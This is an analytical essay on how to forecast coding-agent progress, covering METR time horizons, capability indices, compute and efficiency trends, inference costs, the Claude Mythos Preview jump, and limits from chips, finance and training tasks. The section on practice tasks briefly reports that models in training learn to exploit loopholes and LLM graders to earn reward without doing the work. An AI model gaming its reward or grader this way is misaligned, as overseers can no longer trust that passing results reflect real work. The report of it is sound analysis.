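Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, could not tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. The newest horizons may also be too high because the task lengths behind them are uncertain. METR's note on modelling estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For lengths that METR's staff estimated, the factor is four. Some of the longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter ones that somebody overestimated, which raises the measured horizons of the models that solve them. METR thinks that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

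A 35% error in one model's horizon makes that figure hard to use but barely changes a three-year trend. METR estimates that the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the current tasks. Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days later with a horizon of 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings, or roughly one every 138 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 35% lower, the doubling time becomes 150 days. The same error would distort the trend since 2024 more, because that period covers fewer doublings.

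A fuller reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

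Combining many benchmarks is another way round the shortage of hard tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them. When a benchmark becomes too easy, a harder one can replace it on the same scale, because some models have results on both. Across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, ability at the frontier grew by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By the paper's formula linking ability to METR's time horizons, that growth corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months.

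OpenAI's own version of the index shows a modest recent speed-up. Its best-model trend since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. The 130-day figure matches METR's partly because the rule comes from METR's horizons. The 111-day figure is more informative because it suggests a somewhat faster pace over the past year, though not as fast as the 89-day rate.

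### Training towards what is measured

A trend in test results can also mislead if laboratories train their models for the tests. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 when METR leaves out the 15% of its tasks that are public, while most other models stay within 5 to 10% of their usual horizon. This is a warning sign, but leaked answers probably didn't cause the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the drop comes almost entirely from five machine-learning tasks. Most of those involve making something run faster or score higher, which this model is unusually good at. A handful of tasks that suit one model can therefore add five hours to its horizon.

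Training towards a whole category of work is harder to object to. Laboratories have deliberately made their models better at programming tasks whose results can be checked, which benefits a software team if its tickets are like that. Critics of METR's chart mostly doubt that a team's tickets are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks rarely involve limited resources or mistakes with serious consequences. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that it expects the 99% trend to be similar because its 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

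Figures from real work partly test that reply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its coding agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are larger than METR's curve would predict for seven months. According to the Russian report, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

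If each range is represented by a task in its middle, the success formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This means the horizon doubles every five months, close to the trend on METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. This calculation relies heavily on two data points. Still, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and broken tools, and at nine minutes for Google. It estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

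The gap between tests and real work affects the doubling time only if the gap changes, and for reliable work at OpenAI it does seem to be widening. A team that wants to hand over tickets and rarely revisit them should therefore expect slower progress than the 4.3-month doubling time suggests. The figure can be used with more confidence by a team that is happy to throw away half the attempts.

### Revenue and usage as gauges

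Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, which he considers the hardest to game because companies are unlikely to keep paying for something that does not help them. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

This apparent acceleration doesn't require either company to grow faster. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold each year. Total revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Todd therefore watches whether Anthropic can keep up its rate now that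 it has few customers left to win from OpenAI.

Revenue also lags behind model quality because companies take months to adopt a tool, so sales could keep climbing for a year after models stopped improving. A chip shortage can hold sales down, and higher prices can raise them, regardless of whether models improve. Revenue is therefore weak evidence about whether the spring model will handle larger tickets, though it does help rule out the possibility that the gains exist only on benchmarks.

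Usage has grown much faster than ability. According to the Russian report, agents at OpenAI went from doing half a working day of work per researcher per day to 5.7 working days, an elevenfold rise. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled over roughly the same part of the year. Much of the growth in usage comes from running agents in parallel, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which does not show that an agent could do a thousand-hour task.

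## Work out what drove past gains

To plan beyond the spring model, a team lead needs some idea of how developers achieved past gains. She also needs to know who pays for those gains, because a developer pays for training once, while somebody pays for inference compute every time a model does a task.

Developers have roughly six ways to make a coding agent better. They can spend more compute on pretraining, on reinforcement learning or on each answer, and they can improve the data, the training methods or the harness. Nobody outside the laboratories can divide past gains precisely among these six, partly because the laboratories publish little about their training runs and partly because the sources of improvement depend on each other. For example, a model that hasn't learned to reason gains little from more time to think. Researchers have made the most progress in explaining the gains from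 training, where they can roughly estimate spending and efficiency.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability each operation buys, compared with some earlier set of methods and data. Epoch AI's February 2026 guide to software progress multiplies the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

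If cleaner data lets a developer reach last year's performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a training run of 10^26 operations now achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^26 last year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. On that trend, a laboratory whose largest run used 10^26 operations last year would use 4.1 × 10^26 this year. Epoch's best guess is that efficiency also grows tenfold a year, so the new run would be equivalent to 4.1 × 10^27 operations at last year's efficiency, a 41-fold increase in effective compute.

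Because the factors behind past gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings. Training compute grew 4.1 times, which is about two doublings. Epoch's guess for better methods is ten times, or about 3.3 doublings, so training compute accounts for 38% of the total. But Epoch's 80% interval around that guess runs from 2 to 50 times, and scaling contributed more than better methods at the low end and less at the high end.

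| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 56% |
| 10 times | 41 times | 38% |
| 50 times | 205 times | 27% |

The 4.1 figure is a long-run average and may be too high for the past year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put yearly growth in total AI computing capacity at 2.6 times. Compute for a single training run can grow faster than the total for a while if a laboratory gives the run a larger share of its chips, but not indefinitely. With growth of 2.6 times and Epoch's tenfold efficiency gain, effective compute grows 26 times and training compute supplies 29%.

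### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark scale underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, used that scale to estimate efficiency too. Ho and colleagues assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in size, so compute should explain most of the difference in their ability. With k fixed, b for any other model is the part of its ability that its compute does not explain.

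Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same level. The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. Better methods and data account for about 0.30 of that, and larger runs for the rest.

The weak point is k, because a small change in it makes a large difference inside an exponential. With the Llama 2 family alone, k is 0.20 and efficiency grows about fourfold a year. With Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and efficiency grows about twentyfold a year, because when extra compute adds less ability, more of the progress must have come from better methods. Each family has only four models, and the researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 behaves so differently.

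Epoch's guide collects other estimates, including one that Ho and others made in 2024 from pretraining alone, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Scher.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch's guess, including training after pretraining | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
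| Scher, 2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200 |

(Scher's interval belongs to his overall guess of 20 times, not to the median of 16.)

Some of the spread is noise. Few models have the same level of ability, and laboratories rarely disclose their compute, so any trend in the compute needed to reach that level is based on only a few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training would become 5^12, or 244 million, times more efficient.

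Statistical models avoid such absurd results by making more assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly untrue. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

The estimates also measure different things. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how cheaply later developers can reach a level someone else has already reached. They should find this easier than the first developer did, because they can copy its methods and train on text written by stronger models. A high catch-up rate therefore helps predict when a cheap or open-weight model will match today's best, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best models will improve.

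None of these estimates fully accounts for gains made after pretraining, which matter more to coding agents than to most uses of language models. Epoch cites a rough calculation that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. It also lists a 2023 estimate that a single improvement made after training usually has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Those improvements include tools and other software that a harness supplies, so this is about the closest anyone has come to estimating how much the harness contributes.

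### A few methods that pay off at scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch points out that their algorithms don't look very different.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the best-known changes to language models between 2012 and 2023 each reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory, with transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage directly and now underlie every leading language model. Most of the other changes saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together gave a gain of 7.9 times over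 an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

But these were small models, and the transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 2023 compute budgets and got a gain of 352 times.

They found a second gain that depends on scale, which came from changing how developers split a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Until 2022, many followed a rule that put too much into model size. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference to small training runs but gave a gain of about 3.7 times by 2023. Everything else they counted gave about 2.6 times. Multiplied together, the three gains come to roughly 3,360 times over eleven years, or 2.1 times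 a year. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings.

The result depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve a long way, across roughly five powers of ten in compute, and the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, or internal weights. The researchers' total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000 times for the same period. They did not test better data, and they stopped before reasoning models arrived. Still, the direction of the finding is plausible, since few developers would expect an LSTM to catch up just by being made bigger.

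In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes explains how scaling alone can be counted as algorithmic progress. Suppose the efficiency advantage of transformers over LSTMs was ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets. If everybody had switched to transformers in 2018 and nobody had a new idea for the next seven years, the usual method would still show a tenfold gain in efficiency, or almost 40% a year, even though developers had only built bigger transformers.

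The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers.

So some of the gains attributed to better methods in the table of effective compute are really a return on spending. But the spending would have bought much less without the invention of the transformer, so the gains weren't "just scaling" either. It is therefore a mistake to treat the two factors as independent in a forecast. If growth in compute slows, measured growth in efficiency will probably slow with it. Laboratories may also find new methods more slowly, because an idea that pays off only at scale looks unimpressive in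 a small experiment. Exposing the error in the old rule for dividing a budget, for instance, took many very large runs.

Byrnes thinks the remaining improvements to the core learning method add up to less than ten times since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts other progress into separate groups:

- techniques that let a model handle long passages of text, whose effect he does not try to quantify
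- engineering that keeps chips busy, which has a ceiling because no chip can be more than 100% busy
- better data
- changes that give models new abilities instead of making training cheaper, such as reasoning and the use of tools

It is easy to count the engineering work twice. Byrnes gives the example of a laboratory that uses its chips at 60% of capacity, buys more, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. If the laboratory records that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also records the larger cluster as more compute, it counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold gain a year, though Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

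Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

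His largest factor, data, is also Epoch's other main explanation for rapid progress. Early models learned from messy web pages, whereas developers now filter text heavily, pay experts to write examples and have strong models generate more. In an early example, a smaller model called DistilBERT learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that wasn't counted. Epoch isn't sure that data explains enough of the progress, because some studies leave out models trained this way and still find fast progress.

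Better data explains some recent gains that scale can't. Epoch noted in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. For coding models, the new data included many practice tasks with automatic tests, the kind that Willison credits for the jump in late 2025. Recent progress in coding therefore probably owes less to bigger pretraining runs than the long-run averages suggest.

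### What customers pay for at inference

Estimates of effective compute cover training but not the compute a model uses while it works. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most of the gains from reasoning models came from using more compute at that later stage. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and drew a line through them. The older model fell slightly below the line. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning when both models wrote answers of the same length, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

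| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The mathematics result in the first row required reasoning up to 30 times as long. The shares in the last column show how much of the improvement requires extra computation for every answer. They don't mean that reinforcement learning mattered little, because, as Ord recognises, it taught the model to make use of such long reasoning. The shares also come from a single pair of models, and none of the benchmarks is about code.

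In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would improve models. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on a mathematics contest. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, Ord calculates, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits his estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

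Those gains added little to the cost of training because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Ord gives the example of a model whose reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as its pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

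Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the cost lasts. Ord estimated the slopes from a few unlabelled points, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts. Better training methods can also change the slope. In a smaller study, one method's slope was more than twice as steep as another's on comparable benchmarks.

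Epoch compares the cost of two OpenAI models that reached about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, or about five in a year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Small models may do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs could fall more slowly on real work.

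In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection, that a model's bill can rise for two reasons with very different consequences. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent can do a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the person's cost. If next year's agent does a four-hour task for $24, it uses four times as much compute but still costs 5% as much as the person. A laboratory can repeat that kind of gain many times. If next year's agent instead needs $60 to do a harder one-hour task, it already costs half as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive.

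Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case. He suspects that most progress during 2025 was the first case, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data to show what he expects, so they help clarify the question but are not evidence for his answer.

The nearest thing to a test is Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Ord could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model well past the point where more compute helps. Instead, he took a METR chart of time horizon against cost and divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need for the same task. At their cheapest, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

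Costs rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a 45-minute task therefore cost about $10, compared with $90 for a person. An attempt at a two-hour task cost $240, the same as a person, and about half of those attempts failed. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour.

Ord found that models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which is evidence against Greenblatt. He calls the evidence moderate and cautions that the chart covered few models and that METR appears to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, so the true costs may be several times lower. The models in the chart are also from 2025. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" that measures how cost-effective agents are, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.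 The early results, on speeding up the training of a small language model, were underwhelming, but the newest models could change them.

Ord's case is strong for the first step, from ordinary to reasoning models, but much weaker for what followed. It matters to software teams because the work behind a headline time horizon may cost as much as an engineer at release, even if the price falls quickly afterwards. A team that tests a new model on its own tickets should also record the cost of each attempt with the result, because a higher pass rate may come only from higher spending.

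### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The model performed better than expected from the trend in Anthropic's earlier models. This case shows how much of a gain an outsider can explain.

To measure the jump, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, mostly from internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to its earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. This gave a speedup of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the lines met. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but that later line joins just two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the second of them two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1 instead of 4.3.

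A safer measure is how far ahead of schedule the model was. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about four and a half months of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI found the model around seven months ahead of trend on a cybersecurity version of its index.

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, METR's estimate of the 80% time horizon grew by about six months' worth at the usual rate, but its estimate of the 50% horizon grew by only about two months' worth. Both METR and Anthropic had too few tests that were hard enough. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model, and its error bars were wide.

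The most popular explanation is a larger training run. Material leaked before the announcement described a new tier of models, larger and more capable than Opus. Anthropic later priced Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. That is consistent with a model that costs more to run, though companies also charge more when customers will pay more. Greenblatt expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the gain, and guessed from Anthropic's total computing power that training Mythos took about 10^27 operations.

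That is roughly where the long-run trend in training compute would put a leading model in 2026. So Mythos may have been an ordinary step for the industry but a big one for Anthropic, if Anthropic's earlier models were below that trend.

The slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from the Llama models gives a rough idea of what such a step could do. Suppose Mythos used four times as much training compute as Anthropic's previous models. With a k of 0.168, that adds about 0.23 units of ability, or five months of progress at the usual 0.55 units a year. The other values of k give three and a half to six months. So a larger run alone could explain a jump of about this size, but the factor of four is an assumption, and nobody has shown that a slope from Meta's models applies to Anthropic's.

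Anthropic attributes the gains to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help, which matters for whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive but shared more with outside reviewers. A larger training run could also have contributed. The research may have made such a run work, or it may have found a method that helps mainly in larger runs, as the transformer did.

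Later releases give a little more evidence that size mattered. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was on the old trend line, and in late May Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 still did not go beyond Mythos Preview. An improvement in method that takes little compute should have spread quickly to these smaller models. The inference is weak, because Anthropic may have finished much of the work on them before the research was ready.

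Anthropic has not published the compute behind Mythos, its parameter count, how training was divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or what the research advance was. Without the compute figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement the old methods would have produced at the new size. This affects planning for teams that use smaller, cheaper models. If most of the improvement came from size, those models should get Mythos-level ability only as laboratories learn to reproduce it at lower cost, whereas a better method could reach them with the next release.

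## Check whether the sources of progress can continue

Most past gains needed more chips, money or practice tasks every year. A team lead planning for the next 6 to 24 months needs to know which of these could run short in that time, and how soon she would notice. Nobody can predict when researchers will run out of better training methods.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia booked no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

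Capacity for running agents has grown faster, by 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI. Agents read far more text than they write, so how well a chip serves them depends heavily on how quickly it can move data in and out of memory. Memory speed has been improving faster than arithmetic speed.

The leading labs have also been able to expand their computing power faster than the world's chip supply has grown, because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

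If the two companies' computing power quadruples every year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold, their combined share would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 43% at the end of 2027 and 66% at the end of 2028. By the end of 2029 they would need every AI chip in the world. Chip supply therefore probably won't force a slowdown in the next two years, but it could soon afterwards. To sustain fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

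Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year, but developers have economic reasons not to go beyond roughly nine months. Epoch AI expects them to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can compensate by using more chips at once, and the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

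The slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from the Llama models implies that yearly progress would fall by about 14% if training compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold. If budgets stopped growing, a new training system would improve only as fast as chips become cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold a year according to a trend that *Slowdown After 2028* cites. Yearly progress would then fall by about a third. Both losses would be larger than these estimates, because developers would also lose the methods that work only at scale.

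### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build most of the data centres that AI companies rent. Their investment has been growing by about 70% a year, and the cash that their businesses generate by about 23%. Epoch AI calculates that, if these trends continue, the group's investment will exceed the cash it generates around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to fund further increases from savings, borrowing or new shares. Oracle had already passed this point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

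Investors readily filled the gap at first. By June the five companies had raised $255 billion in 2026, more than twice their total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Investors grew warier in the autumn. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that on 25 November the Nasdaq-100 share index was briefly 20% below its October record, and that Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, traded 11% below its offering price. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18%.

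The next day the Bank of England warned about how companies finance AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and thinks this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

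One of Anthropic's deals shows how this circular financing works. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. Broadcom, which profits when these chips sell, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made similar promises about the rent on the data centres.

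In August, before the sell-off, Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories. That conclusion looks less certain for new deals, which would depend on the credit of suppliers such as Broadcom and Google. By late November, Broadcom's shares were 41% below their high for the year. The cost of insuring the debt of Alphabet, Google's parent, had reached a record high, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

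Lenders have already committed to the Anthropic loan, which they pay out in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Even if lenders refused every new deal from today, chips from deals like this one would keep arriving for months, and laboratories would need more months to train and test models on them. The first models held back by the lack of new loans would probably come out around the start of 2028. Customers would notice a shortage of cash much sooner, because a laboratory can raise its prices or tighten its usage limits overnight.

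### Reinforcement learning compute

In May 2025 reinforcement learning was the fastest-growing part of training, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this pace could not last. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1, released four months earlier. A laboratory can make such jumps while reinforcement learning uses a small share of its training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the largest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year.

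Epoch's best evidence on the size of the gap came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as good as o1. Its reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 operations, at least 170 times as many. If the compute used for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months and that of the largest runs grew fourfold a year, reinforcement learning would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch expected this by 2026 and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

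As far as outsiders can tell, the compute used for reinforcement learning has caught up with the compute used for pretraining, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested in July 2025. Cursor later disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the model it started from, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

But progress did not slow, partly because pretraining started to contribute again. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from later stages of training. OpenAI then fixed its problems with pretraining, and its models' loss fell much faster in 2026. Epoch AI also thinks developers have made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. The 2025 article had allowed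 for this, noting that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains.

The forecast was therefore about right on compute and has so far underestimated progress. But laboratories have used up an unusually cheap source of improvement. None can raise its reinforcement learning compute a thousandfold in a year again, so the next gains have to come from larger total budgets, better methods or better practice tasks.

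### Practice tasks, and work that no program can grade

For a report on the companies that build practice tasks, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at these companies and at AI laboratories in early 2026. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and by one estimate a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on compute to train on it. A bad task therefore usually wastes more money on compute than it cost to buy.

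The people interviewed worried more about the quality of training environments than about funding. Closing the loopholes that let a model earn the reward without doing the work takes many rounds of revision, and managers also have to check that the contractors who write the tasks aren't using a language model to do it. Money is not the main obstacle, since Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year, enough for at least half a million tasks at the usual prices.

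Some training tasks also stop being useful each time models improve. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep replacing old tasks with harder ones.

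AI can write some of the replacements, with some loss of quality. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats environments, tasks and recorded attempts as three separate kinds of data. It finds that the loss from using synthetic data differs about tenfold between them, so a laboratory that automates the wrong kind could use a lot of compute for little gain.

Much of a programmer's work is harder to train for because it has no automatic check. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better design trade-offs. To train a model to produce those solutions, a laboratory needs a grader that can recognise good design. The grader can be a second language model with written criteria, but the model in training may learn to exploit it as well.

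This limit already affects software teams. It may help explain why the average success rate of OpenAI's agents rose sharply between March and October, while the length of task they finish 80% of the time barely grew. The limit isn't absolute, since Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, which also checks style and scope. A team should still expect agents to improve at passing tests sooner than at the things reviewers complain about.

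### Policy

The Democrats' win in the November midterm elections made investors expect tougher AI regulation and more local obstacles to data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected for 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

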